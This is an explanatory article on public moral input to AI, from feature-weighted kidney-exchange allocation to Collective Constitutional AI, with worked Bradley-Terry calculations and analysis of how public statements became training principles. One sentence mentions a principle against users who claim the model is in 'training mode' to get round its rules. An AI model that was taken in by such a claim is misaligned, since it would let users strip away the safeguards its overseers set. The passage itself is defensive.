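# Public moral input to AI, from feature weights to language model constitutions

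## Two ways to put people's moral judgments into a machine

Public moral input to AI is the practice of asking people for moral judgments and using their answers to shape how an AI system behaves. It has taken two main forms. Between about 2017 and 2020, academic researchers worked on narrow systems, such as software that matches kidney donors with patients. They asked people which features of a case, such as a patient's age, ought to count. They then had people choose between cases and used the choices to estimate a feature weight, a number for how much each feature counted. Since 2023, AI companies and non-profits have sought public input on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They mostly collect written principles, rankings of answers, descriptions of values, or criteria for grading answers.

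The organisers of either kind of project face mostly the same decisions. They have to decide whom to ask, which considerations to rule out beforehand (as most people would rule out race in the allocation of organs), whether people respond with choices, scores or sentences, and how to combine responses that conflict. They then need a way to put the result into the machine, and someone may later want to trace a particular decision back to the judgments behind it. The early systems did very little but anyone could inspect them, whereas language models can respond to almost any request but are hard to inspect, even for their makers. This raises the questions of what the change of method gained and lost, and whether people using each approach can learn from the other.

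### Theories and examples

The older work takes its vocabulary from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into computers. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, divided the field's methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

In a top-down system, programmers supply an ethical theory and the facts that matter according to that theory, and the computer derives a verdict. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a very pure example, a program called Jeremy. It applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure, counting everyone affected. For each action and each person affected, the user roughly estimates the pleasure or displeasure and its likelihood. The program converts the first estimate to a number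 from −2 to 2 and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It then multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for all the people affected and recommends the action with the highest total. If an action is very likely to please one person somewhat (0.8 × 1) and somewhat likely to displease another greatly (0.5 × −2), its total is −0.2, so it ranks below any action that scores zero.

The arithmetic is consistent, but most ethicists reject some of the answers. Anderson and colleagues point out that the theory can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, have two broader complaints about top-down systems. First, ethicists support many different theories, and it is hard to justify insisting on one. Second, the theories are too vague to program, conflict in real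 decisions, and can lead to disaster. For example, a computer instructed to minimise harm might calculate that killing all humans minimises harm in the long run. These complaints are strongest where people disagree. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that programmed theories remain reasonable, and even preferable, where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial.

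To build a bottom-up system, researchers start without a theory, collect people's verdicts on concrete cases and train a program to predict them. Freedman and colleagues liken this to one way children learn morality, and to Alan Turing's suggestion that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it. The program may learn superficial patterns that happen to predict the verdicts in its training examples, and then fail on new cases. Even an accurate program may give no reasons, and without them its operators cannot justify a controversial decision or easily check whether the program is working properly. Freedman and colleagues added that the AI of their day lacked a common-sense understanding of the human world. That objection is much weaker now that language models exist, but the lack of reasons is still a problem.

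### Duties scored by ethicists

The Andersons had meanwhile built systems that mixed the two methods. MedEthEx (2006) advised health workers on a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option receives a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting the patient's autonomy. Drawing on the views of ethicists, Anderson and colleagues supplied the correct option for four of the 18 possible cases. They then used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering every correct example and no incorrect one. The resulting principle, which covered the remaining cases, was that the health worker should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if there is any violation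 of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

Why learn rules when one weight per duty would be simpler? Anderson and colleagues held that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate, and two of their own cases bear them out. In the first, a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right option is to accept. Compared with trying again, accepting scores 4 points worse on nonmaleficence, 4 worse on beneficence and 3 better on autonomy. In the other, a man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is free of it and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. Here the right option is to try again, which scores 2 better on nonmaleficence, 2 better on beneficence and 2 worse on autonomy. Call the three weights *n*, *b* and *a*. The antibiotic case requires

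3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*),

and the cancer case requires

*n* + *b* > *a*, and therefore 4(*n* + *b*) > 4*a*.

Together, these give 3*a* > 4*a*, which no positive weight for autonomy can satisfy. This happens because a fully autonomous refusal settles the matter, while a partly autonomous one is only one consideration among others. Designers could fix this by adding a separate feature for full autonomy, but they would first have to notice that they needed it. The same is true of any later method that adds up weighted features.

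Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other dilemmas, such as whether an automated car should take over from its driver. GenEth starts with no features. An ethicist enters cases, names the features present in each and marks the better action. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, the software flags the contradiction, and the ethicist must find a feature that separates them or use a finer scale. Users can trace each clause of the resulting principle to the cases that produced it, which lets them look up the precedent for a decision.

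To test the principles, the Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. The test favored the system, because about 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%. The Andersons wanted a consensus of ethicists and held that machines should make no decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, so they did not need a method for combining the views of a divided public.

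### Named features, learned weights

In the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen described moral agency as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up processes, and thought that engineers were a long way from building anything so sophisticated. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues at Duke University, made a much more modest and therefore feasible proposal. It suggested taking morally relevant features from philosophy and psychology, describing dilemmas by those features, asking people for verdicts and training a classifier on the results. For a self-driving car about to crash, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For deciding who gets a kidney, they might include the chance that the patient's body rejects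 it and how urgently the patient needs it.

Conitzer and colleagues expected people to disagree about which features matter, and even more about which matters most. They did not think a moral AI had to dictate one true answer. Designers could use the values of a particular group, or model each person's values and combine the models by voting. Despite a common worry, they thought a machine trained on human verdicts might do better than humans, because combining many people's views might cancel out individual mistakes, and because a learning algorithm may classify some cases differently from the people who labeled its training data. They also wanted a classifier that people could interpret, because they thought ethics calls for an explanation as well as a correct act.

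Freedman and colleagues, several of them from the same group, implemented the idea for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An important change was that the list of features came from members of the public. They called the method a hybrid approach because it combines a minimum of theory, the list, with learned weights. The algorithm can consider only features on the list, which excludes shirt colour because nobody proposes it as a reason to give someone a kidney. Since the features are ordinary properties with ordinary names, people can understand the basis of a prediction.

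Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that people's moral judgments are inconsistent, both between people and within the same person. They also noted that leaving race off the list stops an algorithm from using it directly, but other features can still introduce subtler bias. They offered their own weights as a proof of concept and advised against using them in a real exchange. The Duke researchers later expanded the method in their book *Moral AI*. As summarised on a BMJ blog, the expanded method has five steps: survey people's moral views, elicit the weights they give to different considerations, idealise the preferences to remove bias that comes from ignorance, aggregate them into group judgments, and model the decision. The idealising step is a large addition, since someone must decide what people would have preferred had they known more.

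### How companies train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, engineers adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it is an unreliable assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, as some documents do.

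Companies therefore train it further, usually first on sample answers of the kind they want and then on comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the usual assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

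P(A over B) = e^*r*<sub>A</sub> / (e^*r*<sub>A</sub> + e^*r*<sub>B</sub>).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning pairwise choices into one score per option, which the kidney study also used. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the whole sequence reinforcement learning from human feedback.

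Constitutional AI, which researchers at the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some of the human comparisons with a set of written principles called a constitution. In the first stage of training, the language model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and engineers train the model on the rewritten versions. In the second, the model chooses between two answers by following an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices supply the comparisons for the reward model. Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used the principles for harmlessness. The public can influence this kind of training by writing the principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, with principles from about 1,000 American adults.

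### Why the list of features disappeared

A kidney exchange makes the same kind of choice every time, and features such as age apply to every patient. A general assistant may be asked for a poem, then about a rash, then about an election. The feature that matters in one request may be whether the answer gives false reassurance, and in another, whether it reveals somebody's address. Nobody can list all such features in advance, and most would be irrelevant to most requests. Freedman and colleagues had recommended their hybrid for constrained domains in which it is clear what is morally relevant. A general assistant's domain is nearly the opposite, which is the main reason the method changed.

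Conitzer and colleagues hoped to get around this problem by finding features abstract enough to apply in every domain, and pointed to work in moral psychology that proposes five foundations of morality: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In principle, one could score a chatbot's answers on these foundations, but someone would have to decide how much harm a given answer does, and that is often most of the moral question. MedEthEx already had this difficulty with a single dilemma, and its interface had to take users through a series of questions to turn a patient's situation into a number between −2 and 2.

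Features had also been a technical necessity. Conitzer and colleagues remarked in 2017 that people naturally describe a dilemma in words, but that such descriptions "will not suffice" for the AI of the time. Language models can process a sentence about honesty as written, so organisers can put that sentence to the public without first converting it into a scale. This lets them ask about far more, but they lose the short table of weights that a patient or a doctor could have read and disputed.

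### Events from 2017 to 2026

The two lines of work overlapped, since researchers were already training AI agents on human comparisons in the year of the Duke proposal.

- **2017.** Conitzer and colleagues published their proposal. Christiano and colleagues published a method for reinforcement learning from human preferences.
- **2018.** Noothigattu and colleagues combined people's judgments about self-driving car collisions into a voting-based system.
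- **2020.** The kidney study appeared in a journal, three years after its last survey.
- **2022.** Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI.
- **2023.** Anthropic published the constitution of its model Claude, and OpenAI announced grants for experiments in democratic input.
- **2024.** Huang and colleagues reported what they believed to be the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. OpenAI released its Model Spec, a document stating how its models should behave.
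- **2025.** OpenAI published the results of a public survey on the Model Spec.
- **2026.** Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a long explanatory constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

### Influence or resemblance

The citations give little evidence that constitutions grew out of feature weights. They do clearly connect the work within machine ethics. Conitzer and colleagues cite the Andersons, and the kidney study cites both Conitzer and colleagues and the 2005 paper that named the three approaches. Machine Ethics, the Andersons' project site, lists a project from 2020 on public opinion in policy decisions. It also lists Edmond Awad among its people. He led the Moral Machine experiment, a huge online survey about self-driving car crashes.

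*Collective Constitutional AI* does not cite the Duke proposal, the kidney study, the Moral Machine or Noothigattu's voting system. Huang and colleagues present their work as a direct descendant of Constitutional AI, informed by research on public participation and democratic theory. The closest they come to machine ethics is a citation of Delphi, a bottom-up system from 2021 that trained a language model on people's moral verdicts. But they and the Duke group both draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences. It predates both projects, and could have led the two groups to similar systems without either reading the other's work. Huang and colleagues also observe that many methods of training on human feedback use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952.

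One reference list cannot represent every public-input project, and people may know work that they do not cite. At least one link also runs through the researchers themselves, since Conitzer and Freedman both co-wrote a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which brought the question of how to combine conflicting judgments to the training of language models.

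## How the kidney allocation study turned survey answers into weights

Freedman and colleagues took three features from the public's list of reasons for giving one patient priority over another: age, health that people can partly control, and general health unrelated to the kidneys. A computer cannot use "general health" until someone defines good and bad health and decides how much it matters compared with age. The researchers therefore described patients by specific values of the three features, asked people to choose between the patients, and used a statistical model to turn the choices into numbers for a matching program.

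### Eight patients and 28 questions

Each feature had two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Drinking represented controllable health, and cancer represented general health. Freedman (2017) explained some of these choices in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, the undergraduate thesis that first reported the data. The younger patient was 30 because a heavy drinker of 20 would have been breaking American law, which might have influenced the answers. The descriptions specified drinking before diagnosis because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list.

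Three features with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patients, or profiles, which form 28 pairs. The researchers recruited 289 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and showed each person all 28 pairs in random order, which produced 289 × 28 = 8,092 choices. Participants imagined that they had one kidney to give. According to the instructions, both patients had joined the list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney, so they differed only in the three features.

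Participants had to pick one of the two patients, so anyone who thought that only a coin toss could fairly decide between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old could not record that view. People also answered quickly, taking seven minutes on average for the whole survey, or at most 15 seconds a question. The fastest finished in a minute and a half. Each person saw each pair only once, so the data cannot show whether people would have answered the same way on another day, and later researchers have doubted that they would.

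The researchers checked whether the screen layout mattered. Half of the participants saw each pair with the patients in the opposite order, and Freedman estimated the scores separately for the two halves. No score differed by more than 0.016 on a scale where the top profile scores 1, and the ranking of the eight profiles was the same.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which engineers also use for reward models, treats every choice as a contest. With a positive score *p* in place of e^*r*, the probability that profile *i* beats profile *j* is

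P(*i* over *j*) = *p*<sub>i</sub> / (*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>).

Software searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers could set the most popular profile's score to 1 and express the others relative to it.

For example, the 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission has a score of 0.236, and the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker has a score of 0.103. The model's probability that a participant chooses the light drinker is

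0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103) = 0.696.

In the counts that Freedman listed for every pair, 201 of 289 participants chose the light drinker, which is also 0.696.

The fit is not always this good. Freedman and colleagues gave an example with three imaginary patients and 100 judges. If 63 judges prefer *a* to *b*, 72 prefer *a* to *c*, and 58 prefer *b* to *c*, the best scores for *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which give predictions of 64, 71 and 59 judges. With *a* fixed at 1, the model has only two scores to adjust and three proportions to match, so improving one prediction makes another worse. In the real survey, seven adjustable scores were fitted to 28 proportions.

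The researchers estimated the scores in two ways. For the direct estimate, they scored each profile separately, ignoring any features it shared with others. For the feature-based estimate, they assumed that a profile's score depends on its features and estimated one weight for each feature. The table shows both estimates and how often participants chose each profile in the contests where it appeared. "Healthy" means no other major health problem.

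| Profile | Chosen | Direct score | Feature-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
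| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.0113 | 0.0117 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.0028 | 0.0034 |

### How the feature weights combine

Freedman and colleagues described the feature-based score as a linear function of the features, meaning that the weights add up. The manual for the software they used, BradleyTerry2's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), makes clear that the adding happens on the logarithm of the score:

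log *p*<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>age</sub>*x*<sub>age</sub> + β<sub>drinking</sub>*x*<sub>drinking</sub> + β<sub>cancer</sub>*x*<sub>cancer</sub> + *U*<sub>i</sub>.

Each *x* is 1 if the patient has the less popular value of the feature and 0 otherwise, each β is a feature weight, and *U*<sub>i</sub> is an error term for differences between profiles that the features do not explain. The published scores correspond to weights of about −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for cancer in remission.

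Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so each unpopular value multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. The factors are 0.089 for being 70, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.291 for cancer in remission. A healthy 70-year-old who drank heavily therefore scores

0.089 × 0.132 = 0.0117,

which is very close to the direct estimate of 0.0113.

The online preprint lists these numbers beside different profiles from those given here. Its table orders the profiles from most to least popular, but the feature-based scores seem to be in order of the profiles' identification numbers. Read literally, the table gives cancer a factor of 0.132 and heavy drinking a factor of 0.291. A 30-year-old with both should then score 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038, but that row shows 0.089. Matching the scores to the identification numbers instead makes all the products correct.

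The survey answers also support the second reading. Under the literal reading, the light drinker with cancer would have only a 31% chance of beating the healthy heavy drinker, but 70% of participants chose the light drinker. Freedman and colleagues put the column in the same order in the preprint, the 2018 conference paper and the journal article, so this looks like an early mistake that nobody corrected. It does not affect their other results, because the simulations used the direct scores.

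When the column is in the right order, three weights reproduce the eight direct scores quite well. This is good evidence that the hybrid approach is readable, as claimed. A doctor could work out any patient's score on paper and see which feature lowered it most.

### Where the scores depart from the majority

The scores match participants' choices less closely than the agreement between the two estimates suggests. For example, a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission has a direct score of 0.036, and a healthy 70-year-old light drinker has a direct score of 0.070. From these scores, the model predicts that about 34% of participants, or 98 people, would choose the 30-year-old. In Freedman's counts, 151 chose the 30-year-old and 138 chose the 70-year-old.

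A majority chose the younger patient in all 16 pairs that differed in age. When the ages were equal, a majority chose the lighter drinker, and when drinking was equal too, the patient without cancer. The rule "compare age first, then drinking, then cancer" therefore predicts the majority's choice in all 28 pairs, while the Bradley–Terry scores get one pair wrong.

This happens because every profile met every other profile equally often, and in such a balanced design the direct scores rank profiles by their total number of wins. The healthy 70-year-old won 56.1% of contests, largely by beating the other 70-year-olds by wide margins. The 30-year-old with both problems won 43.5%, having lost heavily to the other 30-year-olds. Total wins are a reasonable basis for a ranking. But an exchange choosing between these two patients by score would pick the 70-year-old, although most participants chose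 the 30-year-old. The majority was small, and another sample might easily have reversed it.

The model also handles unusual answers poorly. Fourteen of the 289 participants gave the kidney to the least popular patient over the most popular one, when the scores predict fewer than one such answer. These participants may have been careless or may have sincerely believed that the sicker and older patient had the stronger claim. The model cannot distinguish the two because it pools all 8,092 choices and ignores who made them. The standard version also assumes that the choices are independent, according to the BradleyTerry2 manual, although each participant made 28 of them. The published table gives the direct scores to nine decimal places without margins of error.

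### Using the scores to break ties

Kidney exchanges already use weights chosen by committees, often in an ad hoc and opaque way. The US national exchange's policy includes factors such as which hospital registered a pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if the same kind of program used weights from the public.

The program represents the pool as a network. Each point is a patient and their donor, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A loop of arrows is a possible exchange, in which every donor gives a kidney and every patient receives one. Loops have to be short, typically two to four pairs, because all the operations must happen at once. Otherwise, a donor could back out after their patient received a kidney. Some exchanges also use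 chains, which start with a donor who has no paired patient. A matching is a set of loops and chains in which no pair appears twice.

There are often several ways to match the largest possible number of patients. Suppose a pool contains one patient with blood type A whose donor has type B, and two patients with type B whose donors have type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, but not with both, so one type B patient must wait. An ordinary program chooses between them arbitrarily, depending on details of the software. The adapted program chooses the one with the higher score, in two steps:

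1. It finds a matching that includes as many patients as possible, counting all of them equally, and records their number, *Q*.
2. It searches again for the matching with the highest total score, but considers only matchings that include at least *Q* patients.

The scores can therefore never reduce the number of transplants planned that day. Freedman and colleagues gave an example with four pairs, in which the program can match either three patients in one loop or two patients in another. It always matches the three, even if the two have much higher scores.

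They had a good reason for this restriction. The survey only asked people to choose between one patient and another, never between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. A Bradley–Terry score measures how reliably a profile wins, not how much better it is. Almost everyone may agree that one patient should come first while thinking that the difference is small. The researchers pointed out that although the top profile scores more than four times as high as the next one, saving the first patient is not necessarily more than four times as important.

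Treating the scores as measures of importance would lead to absurd results. The other seven scores add up to about 0.48, so a program allowed to arrange fewer transplants for a higher total score would let seven patients, one of each remaining profile, go without a kidney to save one healthy young light drinker. Freedman's thesis suggested fixing this by asking people to compare groups of different sizes. Weights based on those answers could justify dropping the restriction against such trades, but the study did not collect those answers.

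### What happened in the simulations

Freedman and colleagues simulated an exchange to see what effect the scores would have over time. Every day some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the program matched whom it could. Each planned match then had a 50% chance of going ahead, because many real matches fail when surgeons reject an organ or a late test finds an incompatibility. They modelled the simulated patients on the US national exchange where possible, and otherwise on the general population. They ran the ordinary and adapted programs 20 times each, simulating five years each time.

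Both programs matched about 61.7% of pairs. The adapted program's second step does not guarantee an equal total, since each choice of patients affects who is left in the pool for later matches, but the reduction in total matches was negligible. The ordinary program matched about 62% of the patients with each profile, while the adapted program matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

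A second set of runs, which recorded blood types, showed that the effect fell almost entirely on the pairs that are hardest to match. A patient with type O blood can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB blood can give only to a type AB patient. For pairs with either disadvantage, a high score greatly improved the chance of a match and a low score greatly reduced it. The two programs matched all other pairs at roughly equal rates, whatever the patient's age, drinking or health.

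Participants' views on age and alcohol would therefore matter a great deal to a patient with type O blood and very little to most others. The survey hadn't asked about blood types, and participants had no way to foresee this effect. Freedman and colleagues declined to say whether it counts for or against using such scores. One could argue that priorities should matter only where kidneys are scarce, but one could also object that people who are already unlucky in their biology become the only ones whose drinking counts against them.

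### The order mattered and the sizes did not

Because the top two scores were so far apart, the researchers also tested whether the sizes of the scores mattered. They kept the order of the eight profiles but replaced their scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993. The highest score had been more than 300 times the lowest, and now it was less than 1% higher. In another 20 runs of five years, the two sets of scores produced almost the same matches, as did other numbers that preserved the order.

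This result was not guaranteed, because the program adds up the scores of everyone in a matching, so the sizes of the scores can matter when two matchings differ by more than one patient. For example, one matching might contain a patient with the top profile and a patient with the bottom profile, while another contains two 30-year-old light drinkers with cancer. The first matching has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.473), and the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced ones (1.998 to 1.993). The simulations suggest that such cases are too rare, or too evenly balanced, to change the overall result.

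The finding weakens any claim that the weights contain precise moral information. The researchers could have obtained nearly the same allocations by listing the eight profiles in order of priority. The feature weights can also vary considerably without changing that order. With the weights for drinking and cancer held at their estimated values, any age weight between −2.03 and −3.26 puts the profiles in the same order as the estimate of −2.42. Beyond −3.26, the 30-year-old with both problems overtakes the healthy 70-year-old, as the majority of participants wanted. Getting the order right therefore matters most, and the model's main departure from the majority was an error in the order.

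The sizes of the weights still help predict how a randomly chosen participant would answer, since they reflect how lopsided the choices were. They would also matter a great deal in a program that could give up one transplant for another with a higher score. The researchers prevented such trades because they did not trust the sizes for that purpose. Their result therefore shows that rough weights are good enough for breaking ties, but not whether they are good enough for other uses.

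### One set of weights for people who disagree

Under a fixed order, the same profile wins every tie between two given profiles, however divided the public is, and more accurate scores would not change this. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) addresses the problem by reanalysing the same survey answers with a model that economists use to study consumer demand. The model keeps each person's 28 answers together and estimates a distribution of feature weights, with an average and a spread. Whenever a pair enters the simulated pool, the program draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney, so less common views decide some cases.

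Freedman judged the results by the average rank of the patients who received kidneys, according to the weights drawn for each donation. The new method did better on this measure than a single set of scores, and it matched as many patients overall. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because no other method used the drawn weights to choose patients. Drawing weights also makes decisions harder to justify to the people affected. Two patients with identical features could receive different priority because the program drew different weights, and the patient with lower priority might reasonably ask why chance should decide which moral view applied to them. But a fixed order can leave a large minority with no influence on the cases they care about.

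### The limits that the researchers set out

Freedman and colleagues found no fundamental technical obstacle to building such a system. They expected the finding about blood types to hold in a real exchange with more carefully chosen weights, though they had tested it only in simulation. Their reservations were mostly about the survey. It used only two ages, 30 and 70, which is too few for a real policy because the results do not determine how to weight a patient of 50. The participants may not have been representative, and a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

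The researchers also cautioned against reading too much into particular weights. Participants penalised heavy drinking more than skin cancer in remission, but this does not show that they would penalise every unhealthy habit more than every illness. Other examples, such as soft drinks and a cancer not in remission, might well have reversed the result. Freedman's thesis proposed letting features interact, so that drinking could count differently at 30 and at 70. It also warned that the most popular set of priorities is not necessarily the most moral one.

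Participants also received no medical advice. The researchers thought that whoever sets real priorities should be able to ask an expert about the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. Participants had to guess, so the weight of −1.23 combines their guesses about a patient's prospects with how much they cared about those prospects, and the survey gives no way to separate the two.

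## How a constitution drafted by the public was used to train a language model

In the kidney study, participants chose between cases that the researchers had written. Huang and colleagues instead let participants propose rules and vote on each other's proposals. The team worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that experiments with public input into AI. In 2023 they turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. It produces no table of weights, but they published most of the decisions they made between the vote and the training, including one they came to think was a mistake.

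### Collecting statements and votes

The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They told participants that AI researchers would use the rules to train a chatbot and wanted it to behave in line with the public's values. Participants used a version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements and add their own. The researchers changed Polis so that nobody could add a statement before casting 30 votes, which reduced repetition and nonsense.

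In trial runs that started with no statements, participants were often confused and made off-topic proposals. The researchers therefore wrote 21 seed statements as examples. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution, and the others covered a range of views, some of them opposed. One put the common good above individual preferences, while another put personal liberty above collective welfare.

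Huang and colleagues thought the seed statements were unlikely to have made much difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Their published lists give some reason to doubt this. Nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in the final constitution, some almost word for word, such as the one against being threatening or aggressive. These ideas may be so popular that somebody would have proposed them anyway. The researchers had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, and none of those is recognisable in the final text, although one of the eight was about conspiracy theories, which a principle in the public constitution discourages.

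Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, which matches the number of votes per statement. CIP's moderators removed unsuitable statements and rewrote some others, leaving 275. A typical participant therefore voted on only a small fraction of them, whereas everyone in the kidney study judged all 28 pairs.

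### From 275 statements to 75 principles

Huang and colleagues then had to decide how many statements to keep. They ranked them by group-aware consensus, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if every opinion group supports the statement. Polis had found two such groups. The median score was 0.70. The researchers saw no objectively correct cut-off, so they aimed for as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's constitution, which had 95 in its 58 principles by their count. Two people independently split the public statements into ideas, and the team worked down the ranking until it had 95. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% agreement in both groups.

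The researchers kept the public constitution close in length to Anthropic's own because they expected training to work better on a constitution of familiar length and density. But this meant that the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how much of the public's input was used.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the method as more democratic but describes it as a kind of majority rule. The requirement was stricter, because a statement needed strong support in both groups. This prevents either group from imposing its views on the other, but it also excludes a view held by 40% of participants, however strongly they hold it. Both of the opposed seed statements about liberty and the common good were left out for lack of consensus.

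Three researchers then independently merged statements they considered duplicates and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined a statement against racist or sexist remarks, one against encouraging racism, and one against discriminating by race or sexual preference.

Finally, the researchers reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between two answers, the format Constitutional AI requires. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible. They had considered quoting each statement unchanged inside a standard instruction, but preferred the style they knew worked.

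Even small changes in wording can alter what a statement means. An answer can fail to meet the requirement "The AI must respect human autonomy", whereas "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy" only ranks two answers, so one is chosen even if both are bad.

The final constitution had 75 principles. Some were specific, such as one about resisting users who try to get around the rules by claiming the model is in training mode. Others, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "more convenient", left almost all the judgment to the model.

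### How merging changed the weights

In this kind of training, the model that compares the answers applies one principle at a time, drawn at random from the list. An idea that appears in three principles therefore has about three times as much influence on the comparisons as an idea that appears in one, even though nobody assigns weights to the ideas.

Huang and colleagues removed duplicate statements for two reasons. They did not know how a long and repetitive constitution would affect training. They also worried about accidentally giving an idea extra weight, because Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so several people can propose the same thing without knowing it. In their 2023 announcement of the project, they conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense "have better preserved majority opinions". They debated the choice and were not sure it was right.

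Merging did not give every idea equal weight either. In the published list of merged statements, 13 statements about reliability and honesty became eight principles, ten about objectivity became four, and three about disability became one. Disability went from almost a quarter as many entries as honesty to an eighth as many. Nobody voted for this change, which came from the researchers' fine judgments about which statements express the same idea. They merged "The AI should be honest" with "The AI should tell the truth", but kept separate a statement that AI should not lie. Anthropic's own constitution also weights ideas unevenly, because Anthropic never removed the repetition, and the word "harmless" alone appears six times.

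The researchers considered keeping all the statements and using each one in training more or less often according to its consensus score, but did not try it. Published scores ranged from 0.723 to 0.96 among the statements that qualified, so the most popular of these would have come up roughly a third more often than the least popular. Among all 275 statements, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, so the most popular would have come up roughly 24 times as often as the least popular. Minority views would have had some influence instead of none, but the training would also sometimes have rewarded answers for following rules that most people rejected, such as "AI should have emotion".

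Like the kidney scores, a consensus score does not measure how much people care. Almost everyone may want a chatbot to be courteous and to avoid encouraging self-harm, while caring far more about the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that some principles probably matter more to people than others. They also left conflicts between principles to the model. One public principle favours going along with the conversation "without filter" and another favours the least scary response, but the constitution does not rank them. Feature weights can describe much less, but they settle such conflicts. The kidney weights give an answer for every combination of age, drinking and illness.

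### Two models that differed only in their constitution

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, then a smaller and cheaper version of Claude. One used the public constitution and the other used the company's, which the researchers called the Standard constitution. By the researchers' count, the two documents shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on being objective, easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

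Everything else about the two models was the same, including the original training text, the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seeds. This removes nearly every other explanation for a difference in behaviour. However, the researchers compared only one model of each kind, so they cannot tell whether small differences would reappear if they repeated the training.

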